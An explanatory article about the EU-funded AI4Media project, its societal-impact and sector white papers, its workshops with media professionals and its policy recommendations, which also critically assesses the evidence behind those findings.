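# AI4Media's European AI Media Observatory and white papers

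## What AI4Media was and what it published

AI4Media was a network of research centres, universities, broadcasters and technology companies that worked on artificial intelligence for the media from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. The European Union funded it under its Horizon 2020 research programme (2014 to 2020), with grant number 951911. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Thessaloniki, Greece, coordinated the work. Besides scientific articles and software, AI4Media published eleven white papers, which are free reports with no official standing in EU policy. Two deal with the social, economic and political impact of AI in the media, and nine with what media organisations need from AI. The network also built the European AI Media Observatory ("the Observatory"), a website with selected articles, videos and expert profiles on the same questions.

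### Partners, money and aims

CORDIS's *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, lists 30 partners (nine universities, nine research centres and twelve industrial partners) and 35 associate members. Going by the partner list in Idiap's *AI4MEDIA*, a page kept by a Swiss research institute in the network, "industrial" was used loosely. The twelve included the broadcasters Deutsche Welle (Germany), RAI (Italy) and VRT (Flanders), a Dutch audiovisual archive called the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, IBM's Irish branch, and small firms such as the image-recognition company Imagga.

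AI4Media was funded through call for proposals ICT-48-2020. In the text of the call, CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission offered to fund up to four networks of AI research centres because it thought European AI research was too scattered to compete internationally. It asked each network to work with industry, train doctoral students and share its knowledge with other laboratories, and planned a further project to coordinate them.

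The French Ministry of Education's *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020*, a table of open calls, lists a budget of EUR 48 million for the networks and EUR 2 million for the coordinating project. AI4Media was one of the four networks selected. *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), names Yiannis Kompatsiaris of CERTH as AI4Media's leader and describes two of the sister networks, TAILOR (the foundations of trustworthy AI) and HumanE-AI-Net (AI that enhances human intelligence). The Commission suggested grants of up to EUR 12 million per network, which is also a quarter of the EUR 48 million, so AI4Media probably received close to that amount. Divided among 30 partners over four years, it would be about EUR 100,000 per partner per year.

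According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final-period report, AI4Media had three stated aims: to develop new AI technology for the media, to make that technology ethical and trustworthy, and to make AI serve people and society. "Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, which includes being explainable, fair and respectful of privacy.

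The white papers and the Observatory were a small part of a large research programme, and most of the effort went into technology and training. The same report claims more than 430 publications, 45 open datasets and 110 pieces of open software. It also counts 243 students in a doctoral academy that AI4Media ran with the other networks, and EUR 1 million passed on to 20 outside projects. These are the project's own totals, reported to its funder.

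### How an EU project produces documents

Large EU projects divide their work into work packages, each a set of tasks handled by a team from several partners. For each work package, the contract requires the project to submit a set of reports, called deliverables, to the Commission. Deliverables are numbered by work package, so D2.5 is the fifth deliverable of work package 2, which dealt with policy and society, and D11.7, AI4Media's *Final report on dissemination and communication activities* (2024), is the seventh of work package 11.

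A cover sheet lists the authors, the partner responsible, the due date and the delivery date. The second societal-impact paper, for example, was due on 31 December 2023 and arrived five days early. *Pilot Policy Recommendations for the use of AI in the Media Sector* (Krack, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) was two weeks late.

Subjects and dates are therefore largely settled in advance. Schjøtt Hansen, Helberger and colleagues (2022) announced the follow-up for December 2023 in *Initial white paper on the social, economic, and political impact of media*, and gave its number and its method (workshops with people from the industry). The second paper had to follow that plan regardless of what happened to AI in the meantime.

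Before a deliverable goes to the Commission, colleagues from other partners review it. The revision history of the second societal-impact paper, Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and colleagues (2023), in *Final white paper on the social, economic, and political impact of media*, shows how this worked in practice:

- In July 2023 Anna Schjøtt Hansen and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam drew up an outline, and by late October Schjøtt Hansen had drafted the sections still missing.
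- In mid-November the members of work package 2 read the full draft, clarified the text and made its terminology consistent.
- On 1 December the history records the comments of three internal reviewers: Danae Tsabouraki of ATC, a Greek software company; Patrick Aichroth of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation; and Filareti Tsalakanidou of CERTH.
- Schjøtt Hansen finished the revision on 22 December, and four days later Tsalakanidou signed off the version for submission.

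The three reviewers corrected the English, and their comments also led to new sections on how the Observatory operates, added for transparency, and another on the policy workshops. The review system therefore guarantees at least that competent people outside the writing team have read the text and can get gaps filled.

The review does not guarantee independence, because all three reviewers worked for organisations in the same consortium, and CERTH coordinated the whole project. Aichroth and Tsalakanidou had also co-written the pilot policy recommendations that the workshops in the 2023 paper were meant to test and refine. Reviewers could ask for changes but, unlike a journal's referees, could hardly reject a report that the contract required.

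Rasa Bočytė of the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision was both an author and a reviewer of the first societal-impact paper. Krack and colleagues sought slightly broader review. They had reviewers from Idiap and Imagga and invited the entire consortium to comment on the chapter containing their recommendations.

This doesn't make the findings wrong, but readers should treat them as checked by colleagues with a stake in the project. All three deliverables also carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the EU's official opinion.

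### Two series of white papers, and who they were for

The eleven white papers came from two different parts of the project, and it matters which, because the authors had different jobs.

Legal and media scholars in work package 2 led the writing of the two societal-impact papers. That work package had to assess the political, economic and social risks of AI in the media, recommend policies, draw up a research agenda and develop the Observatory. The first paper has four authors, three from the University of Amsterdam and one from the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. In an article about the paper, AI4Media (2022) also credits KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose legal researchers led the policy recommendations. The second paper has nine authors, including four from KU Leuven and one from the Austrian institute Joanneum Research.

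Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues meant the first paper as a "reader's guide" for media professionals, AI developers in the sector and researchers interested in the subject. They addressed its recommendations to policymakers as well. The second paper focuses more on policy and ends by discussing what legislation could do to support responsible use of AI in the media.

The nine sector papers grew out of AI4Media's use cases, seven trials in which media organisations and AI researchers built and tested tools for real media tasks, such as detecting disinformation, producing news, testing video games, composing music and organising picture collections. According to AI4Media's *Aligning AI research with media industry needs*, the papers set out the problems that media companies face in each area and what they require from a tool, including trustworthy AI. They were written mainly for AI researchers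 and developers. ATC's *Aligning AI research with media industry needs* describes a more ambitious aim, to steer European AI research towards the needs of the industry.

The first seven papers gave researchers advice from the media industry, but DW Innovation, the innovation team at project partner Deutsche Welle, also recommended them to media practitioners and policymakers. By 2024, some of the advice was for the industry instead. AI4Media's *The media sector on its AI journey* is written for media organisations, both those wondering how to start with AI and those that have used it for a while and doubt whether they have the right skills and policies.

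The Observatory had the broadest audience of all. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues describe it as a single place where media organisations, civil society, policymakers and researchers can find information, experts and events. Any white paper in this field goes out of date, and they saw the Observatory as the answer to that problem.

### Chronology

The dates of the deliverables below come from their cover sheets, and the dates of the sector papers come from *White Papers*, the AI4Media page that lists the whole series.

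- **1 September 2020:** start of the funding
- **28 February 2022:** first societal-impact paper (D2.2, 124 pages)
- **15 September 2022:** pilot policy recommendations (D2.4, 104 pages), due on 31 August
- **12 October 2022:** seven sector papers
- **April 2023:** trial version of the Observatory
- **October 2023:** official launch of the Observatory
- **26 December 2023:** second societal-impact paper (D2.5, 62 pages)
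- **31 August 2024:** end of the funding
- **23 and 24 October 2024:** two more sector papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the first societal-impact paper, the pilot recommendations and seven of the nine sector papers had appeared. Those documents describe the media's hopes and worries about AI just before chatbots reached the general public. Only the second societal-impact paper and the last two sector papers could take account of what followed.

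The October 2024 dates fall almost two months after the funding stopped, but the partners probably wrote both papers under the grant and put them online afterwards. The final-period report, which covers the period to 31 August 2024, already mentions nine white papers. *The media sector on its AI journey* looks back on three and a half years of work within AI4Media, which suggests it was written in spring 2024.

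### Terms

"Media" has different meanings in the two series, so a statement about "the media" in one may not apply to the other. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues use the word narrowly, for news organisations, public service broadcasters and media archives, which they regard as core democratic institutions. They consider social media platforms only as distributors of news, and they leave film, games and music to a list of further reading. The sector papers do cover games and music.

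Their definition of AI, however, is broad. It covers any full or partial automation of a task or decision that would previously have required human intelligence, in this case a media professional's, so a program that follows fixed rules counts as AI, as does one that learns from data.

Three applications recur in both series. A recommender system is software that chooses which articles or programmes to show each user. Content moderation means deciding which user comments or posts to keep, hide or remove, a job that people and software often share. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request.

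Two other European observatories have confusingly similar names. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded body that deals with disinformation. According to Cortés and Scantamburlo's *Ethical Observatory Report* (2021), the University of Venice and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center set up the Observatory on Society and AI in 2019 within the EU project AI4EU, and it covers the ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural sides of AI in general.

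## Societal impact: a literature review and six workshops

Two papers examine how AI in the media affects society. Schjøtt Hansen, Helberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed the existing literature, while Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and colleagues (2023) ran six workshops with roughly a hundred people who build AI for the media, use it or study it.

### The 2022 literature review

For the literature review, the authors and other experts from the network picked a set of core texts, mostly from media studies. They then used snowballing, which meant following the bibliographies to further texts and treating anything that kept turning up as a new starting point. They did not aim for completeness. A text had to deal explicitly with AI, connect it to media work, and add something about its effects on the profession or on the media's role in society. Snowballing is good at finding the works a field considers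 important, but it tends to miss work that the collected texts don't cite. The authors partly made up for this by running extra searches on topics that seemed poorly covered.

The longest chapter describes what AI could do and what could go wrong at each stage of media work, from finding stories through production, distribution and comment moderation to archiving. Reuters, for instance, built News Tracer, a tool that sorts Twitter posts into clusters and checks their credibility. It spotted breaking stories at least half an hour before journalists did. In a BBC experiment, articles were to be assembled from small, reusable pieces of text kept in an archive, but the journalists who wrote the pieces found this much slower than writing an ordinary article, because each piece had to make sense on its own.

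From this material and from more general writing on AI, the authors drew six societal concerns:

- bias and discrimination
- media independence and commercialisation
- unequal access to AI
- job losses, monitoring of staff and professional control
- privacy, transparency, accountability and liability
- manipulation and disinformation as a threat to media institutions

The discussion of media independence starts from the old conflict between a news organisation's editorial and commercial interests. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues think AI makes this conflict worse, because it needs data and computing infrastructure that mostly come from five companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Publishers also rely on search engines and social networks to reach readers, which tempts them to produce whatever circulates well there. Some have also accepted money from Google and Meta for innovation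 projects.

The evidence is strongest on funding. Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz studied Google's Digital News Innovation Fund in 2020 and found no direct influence on the publishers it paid. But some recipients reportedly censored themselves, and Google used the fund as a bargaining chip when the EU was negotiating stricter rules. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues disclose in a footnote that several AI4Media partners had also received money from such funds.

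The argument about reaching readers is weaker. If publishers chase clicks, they may produce less political news, and other research links less political news to lower political participation. Each step is plausible, but the authors give no example of AI lowering participation in this way. They also concede that audience data could make the media more responsive to people who now find them elitist.

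Access to AI depends partly on a news organisation's size. A 2019 survey of 71 news organisations by Charlie Beckett of the London School of Economics found that local and regional media with small budgets were falling behind. In Germany, Google's fund mainly supported publishers that were already large. Local newsrooms could gain a lot from automated reports on minor sports matches and small events, which they have no staff to cover, but they are the least able to pay for the tools.

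Language is the other source of inequality. Developers build most tools in English and train them on English data, and the versions for other languages often work significantly worse. In a country with as many languages as India, poor moderation may keep speakers of minority languages out of public debate. The authors recommend funding for media diversity, and models that developers can adapt to new languages without starting again.

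The review came out nine months before ChatGPT. It covers automated news texts and deepfakes (faked but realistic images, video or sound), but not chatbots that answer a reader's question so fully that the reader never visits the news site. Its cases come mostly from the United States and Northern Europe. The review acknowledges this, and also calls much of the literature speculative because the long-term effects had yet to appear. A review of this kind can show which harms scholars expect and why, but not how often those harms occur in newsrooms, since even ten articles warning of the same danger show only that scholars expect it.

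### Three industry workshops

For the second paper the team picked three topics on which the literature offered little practical guidance.

In April 2022 six commercial and public service media organisations from Europe met online for two hours to discuss how to judge whether a recommender system is successful. The usual measure is how well it predicts clicks. Participants also wanted to measure things such as the range of subjects a reader comes across, but found it hard to turn editorial values into numbers. They had no benchmarks for comparing their systems with those of other media. Organisations that buy a recommender from a supplier often lack the knowledge or bargaining power to get it adjusted.

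A large commercial publisher from Denmark presented its own solution, a scheme with four "value domains" for designing and judging AI systems:

- moral responsibility (fairness, privacy, avoiding harm)
- public service (truthfulness, pluralism, relevance)
- economic value (cost, appeal to valuable customers, independence from the tech giants)
- technical excellence (good performance with little data and computing)

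Suppose the publisher wants its recommender to show readers a wider range of topics. This is good for pluralism, but readers may click less, and the extra models and tests cost money. With the scheme, the editors, engineers and managers have to state what they are giving up, though the decision is still theirs. They could then test the new model separately on the front page and on the inside pages, and decide where diversity matters more than clicks. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues recommend reviewing such trade-offs at every stage, from choosing the data to running the finished system.

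The second workshop, on content moderation, took place online on 6 February 2023 with nine participants. Their main complaint was a shortage of data. One participant, who was building a moderation tool for Facebook, could collect comments through the platform's data interface but not those that moderators had already removed, which would have been the most useful training examples. Participants also said that moderation works worse in languages other than English, because systems trained mainly on English miss abuse in them and because platforms impose Western, often American, ideas of hate speech and remove too much.

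Two participants had tried to work around the shortage with transfer learning, which means retraining an existing model for a similar language. They reported high accuracy with only 10 to 20% labelled data, presumably meaning 10 to 20% of what a new model would need. If so, a team could label 1,000 to 2,000 comments instead of 10,000. This would matter a great deal for small languages, but it is only a promising lead because the white paper doesn't give the languages, the models or the accuracy.

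Only two of the nine participants in the meeting came from media organisations, an Austrian newspaper and a German broadcasting company. Several others developed moderation tools for a living, and one ran a project that AI4Media had funded. The group's first proposal was better conditions for local and open-source moderation tools, which may well be right but would benefit some of the participants.

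The audiovisual archives workshop was the only one held in person. On 23 and 24 March 2023, twelve participants from the Balkans and the Mediterranean met at the Croatian public broadcaster HRT in Zagreb. The organisers chose the region because the 2022 review had found so little about it. The archives were experimenting with face recognition and automatic subtitles but had hardly built AI into their daily work. Most of their money went into digitising old recordings, few models existed in their languages, and their collection management software didn't connect easily to AI tools. Participants suggested applying for digitisation and AI funding together, and sharing tools among countries with similar languages.

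Small workshops like these are good for learning how a problem arises. Few outsiders would have guessed, for example, that the missing Facebook comments were the ones that mattered. But the workshops can't show how common a problem is. The organisers invited people who already worked on the topic, some through their own contacts. Even if all six publishers had struggled to measure diversity, we would learn little from that about the thousands of publishers that didn't attend.

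The European Commission's *AI in the European Media Industry Outlook*, which draws on a broad sample, reports that 35% of news media companies used AI-based tools in 2024, compared with 38% in the audiovisual sector and 51% in video games. Beckett had already found in 2019 that about four in ten of 71 news organisations used AI. The two surveys may define AI differently, but the comparison suggests that Beckett's organisations were keener on AI than the sector as a whole.

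None of the three workshops dealt with disinformation, the last of the six concerns. AI4Media addressed it in a white paper on generative AI and disinformation, written jointly with the EU-funded projects vera.ai, AI4Trust and TITAN. AI4Media and vera.ai also developed a method for detecting AI-generated images. According to AI4Media's *New Use Cases Demo Videos Now Live!*, the method is now part of a browser plugin used by over 130,000 journalists and fact-checkers, and the news agency AFP has used it to debunk false images.

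### Nine provocative statements

The other three workshops were held to test the pilot policy recommendations of 2022. For the recommendations, Krack and colleagues had identified problems that media companies, researchers and legal scholars face with AI, proposed remedies to EU policymakers, and examined whether a European code of conduct for digital media was feasible. They drew on the consortium's own research and on a survey that, according to AI4Media, had 150 responses from AI researchers and media professionals.

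Each policy workshop began with a presentation of the pilot recommendations. The participants then did an exercise with "provotypes", a term from design research for prototypes that are meant to provoke. They went round three corners of the room, spent ten minutes in each, and stuck notes with their reactions to three deliberately one-sided statements:

- **Media:** Generative AI should write more of the news. Platforms should never remove legal editorial content. Media organisations should simply use convenient products like OpenAI's and not develop open-source tools in-house.
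- **Research:** Platforms will close their data interfaces and researchers will lose access. Developers must choose between too little training data and illegal or unethical datasets. AI research should never rely on money from big tech.
- **Regulation:** Big tech wants strict AI rules in order to eliminate small competitors. The law should always require disclosure of AI use. All AI in the media should count as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then still a draft.

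In a last exercise everyone wrote down three wishes for policy, which small groups sorted and ranked.

*AI4Media Results in Brief* covered the first three workshops. The first, at a journalism conference in Zurich on 22 June 2023, drew 25 to 30 participants from newsrooms and universities (Schjøtt Hansen and Krack, 2023). The second, on 4 October, was part of AI4Media's general assembly in Pisa and drew 30 to 40 people, many of them technologists (Schjøtt Hansen, Dutkiewicz and Krack, 2023). The third, on 28 November, drew around ten scholars from the AI, Media and Democracy Lab at the University of Amsterdam, Schjøtt Hansen's university (Krack and Schjøtt Hansen, 2024). Zurich was therefore the only one of the three that mainly reached people outside the organisers' own institutions and project.

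The three short reports record these reactions to four of the statements:

| Statement | Zurich | Pisa | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose AI use | Almost all agreed | Agreed that disclosure is vital, but not for every use | Agreed that disclosure is vital, but not on when and to whom |
| All media AI is high-risk | Several wanted only some uses to count | Everyone disagreed | The vast majority disagreed |
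| Big tech wants strict rules | Most disagreed | Split | Split |
| Never rely on big tech money | Nobody saw a way around it | Split | Split |

Workshop participants agreed most clearly on the principle of disclosure, but less so on how widely to apply it. In Pisa, many warned that if everything were labelled, people would click the labels away unread, as they do with cookie notices. Some wanted disclosure only for uses with a large effect, and others wanted to exempt films and entertainment, where a label could spoil the experience.

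Opinions differed most on whether big tech firms want strict rules. Some argued that they do, because large companies cope better with heavy regulation than small ones. Others answered that without regulation the big companies make the rules themselves, or that they don't fear small competitors.

Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues present this in the white paper as a split between professions, with the media professionals disagreeing, the scholars agreeing and the technologists in between. But in the short report on Amsterdam, Krack and Schjøtt Hansen describe the scholars as divided, and quote one scholar's note that big tech wants "NO regulation to eliminate competitors".

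There are other discrepancies. According to the white paper, everyone at all three workshops accepted that big tech funding is hard to avoid, but some participants in Pisa fully agreed that research should never rely on it. The white paper also reports that the Zurich participants asked for strong regulation to protect media independence, whereas Schjøtt Hansen and Krack recorded that some of them worried very strict regulation would make independence harder to maintain. The white paper names Pisa as the only workshop where the environment came up, but the environment is also on the Amsterdam wish list.

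The short reports are the better source for these results, although they summarize sticky notes from an exercise that allowed about three minutes per statement. The reports are useful as a collection of arguments but worth very little as an opinion poll of the three professions, and differences between the groups could easily come from who happened to attend.

### Six policy needs and the final recommendations

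From all six workshops, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues derived six policy needs:

- **Transparency** within media organisations, towards the audience, and from the companies that sell AI tools
- **Support for research**, with access to data held by AI providers, datasets that people can share, and long-term funding
- **Responsible development**, with staff training, guidelines, lasting funding and partnerships between public and private organisations
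- **Smaller AI divides**, with help for small organisations, regional cooperation, and data and tools for languages other than English
- **Less concentrated power**, with funding independent of big tech, public and open-source models, and a stronger negotiating position towards suppliers
- **A global and societal focus**, which covers harms such as job losses, copyright infringement and environmental damage

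The authors chose these needs for their impact on the industry and for how strongly and how often participants raised them. The second criterion has the weakness already described, since it counts mentions by participants, most of whom the authors had invited. Long-term funding appears under two of the six headings, and funding independent of big tech under a third. The Zurich participants ranked funding first, and those in Pisa were all partners in a project whose grant had less than a year to run. The demand for funding was therefore predictable, though not necessarily wrong.

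The team intended the six needs to feed into the final policy recommendations (D2.6), due in August 2024. According to AI4Media (2024), Schjøtt Hansen presented all six at an event in Brussels on 19 June 2024, alongside recommendations that the team planned to send to the Commission by the end of August. Those recommendations included sustainable funding and access to the data interfaces of large platforms, both of which are among the six needs. It is unclear whether the final text includes all six, because CORDIS lists policy recommendations among the project's results without giving their content.

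Participants in the 2023 workshops had written wish lists for regulation. By June 2024 the EU had adopted the AI Act and two laws on digital platforms, and media practitioners and panellists in Brussels instead asked for a pause in new legislation so that regulators and newsrooms could learn to apply these laws. They wanted to revisit them in a few years, once their effects were known.

### The findings against later evidence

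Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if its editor checks the article and takes responsibility for it, but a website that publishes AI-written news unchecked must label it.

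This is weaker than what most of the Zurich participants wanted, and the opposite of the view of some scholars in Amsterdam that media should always disclose. It also differs from the suggestion in Pisa that disclosure should depend on the impact of each use, because for text the Act's requirement depends on whether a human has checked it and someone is responsible for it. Deepfakes have no such editorial exception, but the Act allows a lighter form of disclosure in evidently artistic or fictional works, which is close to what some in Pisa asked for.

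The workshops therefore identified the right difficulty, where to draw the line, but did not settle on the solution that lawmakers chose. Shortly before the law passed, *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) examined the draft article, then numbered 52, and still treated its interpretation as an open problem.

Colom, Poblet and Murray (2026) wrote a newer literature review, *Media, Democracy and Generative AI*, for The Data Tank, an organisation that works on the reuse of data. It summarises 221 academic, industry and policy sources on what generative AI means for public interest media in Europe. Several of the 2022 concerns about independence and access appear in it almost unchanged: power in the hands of a few companies, small media at a disadvantage, and a bias towards English.

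The main threat to publishers' business has changed. In 2022 the worry was that publishers would depend on big tech for tools, readers and grants. Colom and colleagues describe AI companies that copy publishers' articles without paying and then keep the readers, who read a summary instead of clicking through to the source. The copying also overloads publishers' websites, a problem that small organisations find hardest to handle.

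The six policy needs cover this only in part. Copyright appears as one risk among several under the last heading, and the fifth deals with bargaining power for customers buying AI tools, not for publishers whose work AI companies have taken. Colom and colleagues discuss a levy on AI companies to fund public interest media, and collective licensing, for which Danish press publishers already have an organisation. They also conclude that technical solutions, training and individual licensing deals will not be enough on their own, so the emphasis on staff training in 2023 looks rather modest.

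The 2026 review has the same limitation as the 2022 one. It shows that researchers and policy experts still have these concerns four years later and can now cite more evidence for them, but it doesn't show how many publishers have lost readers or income to AI. That number has to come from traffic figures and company accounts.

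## Nine white papers on AI in particular media sectors

Seven of AI4Media's nine sector papers were published in 2022, and each of these covers one use case. Deutsche Welle and ATC added AI functions to two tools for checking online content, and *AI Support Needed to Counteract Disinformation* (AI4Media, 2022) describes what fact-checkers wanted from such functions. *AI for News* (Libot, Bauwens and Lemay, 2022) presents VRT's Smart News Assistant, a set of tools for journalists. *AI in Vision* (Bruccoleri, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2022) covers television production at RAI.

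The other four use cases lay mostly outside the newsroom. *AI Techniques and Tools for Social Sciences and Humanities Research* (Bocyte and van Kemenade, 2022) is about scholars who study media collections. *AI for Video Game Testing and Music Processing* (AI4Media, 2022) covers software that checks games for errors and tools that analyse or generate music. *Exploring AI music composition tools for humans* (Garcia Saez, 2022) is about composing with AI, and *AI Technology in Image & Video Organisation* (AI4Media, 2022) covers sorting large picture collections.

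The two 2024 papers cover several use cases. AI4Media's *The media sector on its AI journey* looks at how organisations adopt AI, and *Empowering Media with Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Plaum, Bruccoleri and colleagues, 2024) reviews generative AI sector by sector.

| Paper | Year | Authors' organisations | Sector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Support Needed to Counteract Disinformation* | 2022 | Deutsche Welle, ATC | Disinformation | Questionnaire: 19 fact-checking and verification practitioners |
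| *AI for News* | 2022 | VRT | News | Questionnaire: 49 news professionals; research in VRT's newsroom |
| *AI in Vision* | 2022 | RAI | Video production | Two questionnaires: 35 outside experts, more than 40 RAI employees |
| *AI Techniques and Tools for Social Sciences and Humanities Research* | 2022 | Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision | Research on media | Interviews, workshops, desk research |
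| *AI for Video Game Testing and Music Processing* | 2022 | modl.ai (AI tools for games), IRCAM (a French music research institute) | Video games, music processing | Two surveys of industry partners |
| *Exploring AI music composition tools for humans* | 2022 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Music composition | Use case with composers who had already worked with AI |
| *AI Technology in Image & Video Organisation* | 2022 | Imagga | Image and video organisation | Online questionnaire |
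| *The media sector on its AI journey* | 2024 | Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, VRT | Adopting AI | Two group discussions with 16 organisations |
| *Empowering Media with Generative AI and Large Language Models* | 2024 | Deutsche Welle, RAI, Imagga, IRCAM, modl.ai, Barcelona Supercomputing Center; edited by ATC | Generative AI | Experience of the 12 authors |

### Television production at RAI

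Bruccoleri and colleagues start from a newsroom that has to report an unexpected event, such as a flood. The work has three parts, which can run at the same time. Camera crews and social media posts provide the first pictures. Producers look for older footage of the place in the archive, or build a virtual reconstruction of it. They also add maps, statistics and reports about earlier floods.

RAI saw a use for AI in each part. Speech recognition and software that identifies people and objects would label the footage so journalists could search it. Other tools would steady shaky phone video, turn data into graphics or check whether a clip was fake.

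RAI tested this plan with two surveys in 2021. It reached the outside experts through its own network, in countries such as France, the UK and Denmark, and 22 of the 35 had been in their jobs for more than six years. They expected AI to improve speed and quality more than to cut costs. In three areas they had high hopes but thought much less of the tools they had (both scores have a maximum of 1):

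- **Social media analysis:** 0.92 for expected benefit, 0.55 for existing tools
- **Summarising content:** 0.92 and 0.60
- **Virtual 3D content:** 0.90 and 0.58

In the second survey, RAI employees judged 59 specific functions, such as turning speech into text. Their top ten were mostly repairs to sound and pictures, with stabilising amateur video in first place. Translation was the only function for which more than half (52.5%) used a tool. Only 4.2% used one to detect deepfakes, which would be one person out of 24 or two out of 48.

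Bruccoleri and colleagues found the largest gaps in removing noise from video, improving the resolution of audio, identifying people in video, and removing the blocky patterns that compression leaves in amateur footage. Employees considered these functions important, but few had tools for them. Transcription tools also disappointed, although many employees already used them.

The ranking is not fully reliable because RAI calculated each score only from people who chose to comment on that function. If five people comment on one function and all strongly agree that it is essential, it scores 1. If 40 people comment on another, and half strongly agree while half fairly agree, it scores about 0.83, assuming the answers have evenly spaced weights, even though far more people want it.

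Technicians were also overrepresented, as Bruccoleri and colleagues acknowledge, and this may explain why repairs did so well. The survey is a good guide to what RAI's technicians lacked in 2021, but I wouldn't use it to set a broadcaster's priorities.

### What the other sectors wanted

In the survey by Libot and colleagues, 80% of respondents were interested in a fact-checking toolbox and 69% in a dashboard that collects news from many sources. Fewer wanted help turning a story into other formats (59%) or an editor that suggests pictures and background while they write (56%). A score for the diversity of each story came last, at 47%. Libot and colleagues suggest measuring diversity across a period of coverage, since a single story can't include every point of view.

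Many fact-checking tools already existed, but they were so complex that only specialists used them. In Deutsche Welle and ATC's survey, one specialist said that 85% of the suggestions from a system that picks out possible disinformation were not suitable for fact-checking. Another said fact-checkers hardly ever found deepfakes and mostly saw "cheap fakes", simple manipulations that people can detect without AI. Even so, 84% of respondents had a high or moderate need for help with detecting synthetic media.

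AI4Media's summary of the seven papers names the demands that recur in almost every sector: tools that users can understand, interfaces that are easy to use, and human control over the results. The reasons differ:

- **Explanations:** Fact-checkers have to justify their verdicts, and calling a real video fake would damage their reputation. Scholars need to know how a tool works before they can adapt it to a new research question.
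- **Integration:** Game companies were willing to spend more time on getting a tool to work, as long as it fitted easily into their production process. Journalists wanted something simple from the start.
- **Control:** One respondent to VRT's survey insisted that journalists and editors must keep final responsibility for what they publish. For composers, control means freedom to combine tools in their own way, and they also need powerful computers.

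Scholars had good tools for text but not for images and sound. Imagga's paper is the most commercial of the seven, presenting lower costs and new income from picture collections as the main benefits.

The demand for trustworthy AI is harder to judge. Of the news professionals, 67% had never heard of the term, yet 89% called privacy protection a necessary feature. Survey respondents can easily mark a feature as important just because it sounds sensible. The fact-checkers' answers are more convincing because they had a concrete use for explanations, and none had come across a verification tool with dedicated features of this kind.

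All these samples were small and selected. Deutsche Welle and ATC chose the 19 fact-checkers for their specialist knowledge, and 84% of that group is 16 people. VRT's own staff made up 32 of the 49 news professionals.

Several authors were also building tools that they reported a need for. Deutsche Welle and ATC were adding functions to the verification platform Truly Media, and AI4Media planned to add functions from the project to Imagga's moderation platform. AI4Media's *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications* (2022) names modl.ai as a supplier of AI tools to game makers. These authors know the problems well, but they're unlikely to conclude that their own tools aren't needed.

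AI4Media's online survey, launched in December 2021, reached more people. *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry* (Tsalakanidou, 2022) reports answers from 98 AI researchers and 52 people in or close to the media. In the media group, 71% saw a clear value in AI for their organisation, but 58% said it had no AI strategy. This supports the impression from the sector papers that interest in AI was ahead of practice, although only 54% of the media group worked for public service media or media and entertainment companies.

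### Adopting AI: five paradoxes and eight parts of a strategy

The white paper on the AI journey is meant to help organisations write an AI strategy, which many lacked. Three authors from the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision and one from VRT held two online sessions in June 2024. The participants rarely bought finished tools, because these worked poorly on their material. Most experimented first, sometimes with a simple plugin for the chat program Slack so that staff could see the tool was still on trial. Some bought a product to learn what it could do and then built their own version.

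From the discussions the authors derived five "paradoxes":

- **Fast individuals, slow organisations:** Employees try out tools such ChatGPT on their own, often without considering the risks, while their employer is still working out a policy.
- **Expertise in a few teams:** Developers may understand new AI laws better than the legal department does, and the people who buy AI tools may know less about the risks than the research team.
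- **Resistance and fear of missing out:** Staff worry about their work, while the organisation worries about falling behind.
- **Tailored tools and protected data:** A film archive needs software trained on its own damaged footage, but has to give that footage to a developer who might later use it for something else.
- **Smooth products and critical users:** Employees expect tools as polished as those of OpenAI or Google, but a polished tool discourages them from questioning its results.

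I would call these tensions, since an organisation can ease most of them. One public broadcaster made its AI assistant voluntary and let early users tell their colleagues about it. Some reluctant employees then wanted to try it too. Participants also suggested an AI task force that includes lawyers, personnel managers and buyers, so that knowledge spreads beyond the research team.

The authors then propose eight elements for an organisation's AI strategy:

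1. **Role in AI development:** whether to supply data, test early tools or develop products with others, and which partners to avoid
2. **Experiments and deployment:** rules for trials, with criteria for success that the organisation sets beforehand
3. **Jobs and skills:** what training staff need, and which tasks they should not hand over to AI
4. **Environmental impact:** how to measure it and take it into account when choosing suppliers
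5. **Data for training:** who may train AI on the organisation's material, and on what terms
6. **Transparency:** how to tell users and the public where the organisation uses AI
7. **Ethics and law:** who decides in difficult cases, perhaps with an AI ethics officer
8. **Risks:** what could go wrong with each application, including misuse

The second element matters because AI tools often add work that is easy to overlook. Suppose a journalist needs 60 minutes to type up an interview. An AI tool does it in one minute, but the journalist spends 15 minutes preparing the recording and 20 minutes correcting names. The tool saves 24 minutes, not 59, and the newsroom will only notice if it times the whole task.

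On the fifth element, the white paper found no AI charter that set out how a broadcaster would handle the use of its archive for training, even though technology companies were already making deals for access to media archives.

The list is a useful agenda for a first meeting. It doesn't cover what to do when two elements conflict, for example when the supplier with the best tool also wants the archive, because the choice of values is deliberately left to each organisation.

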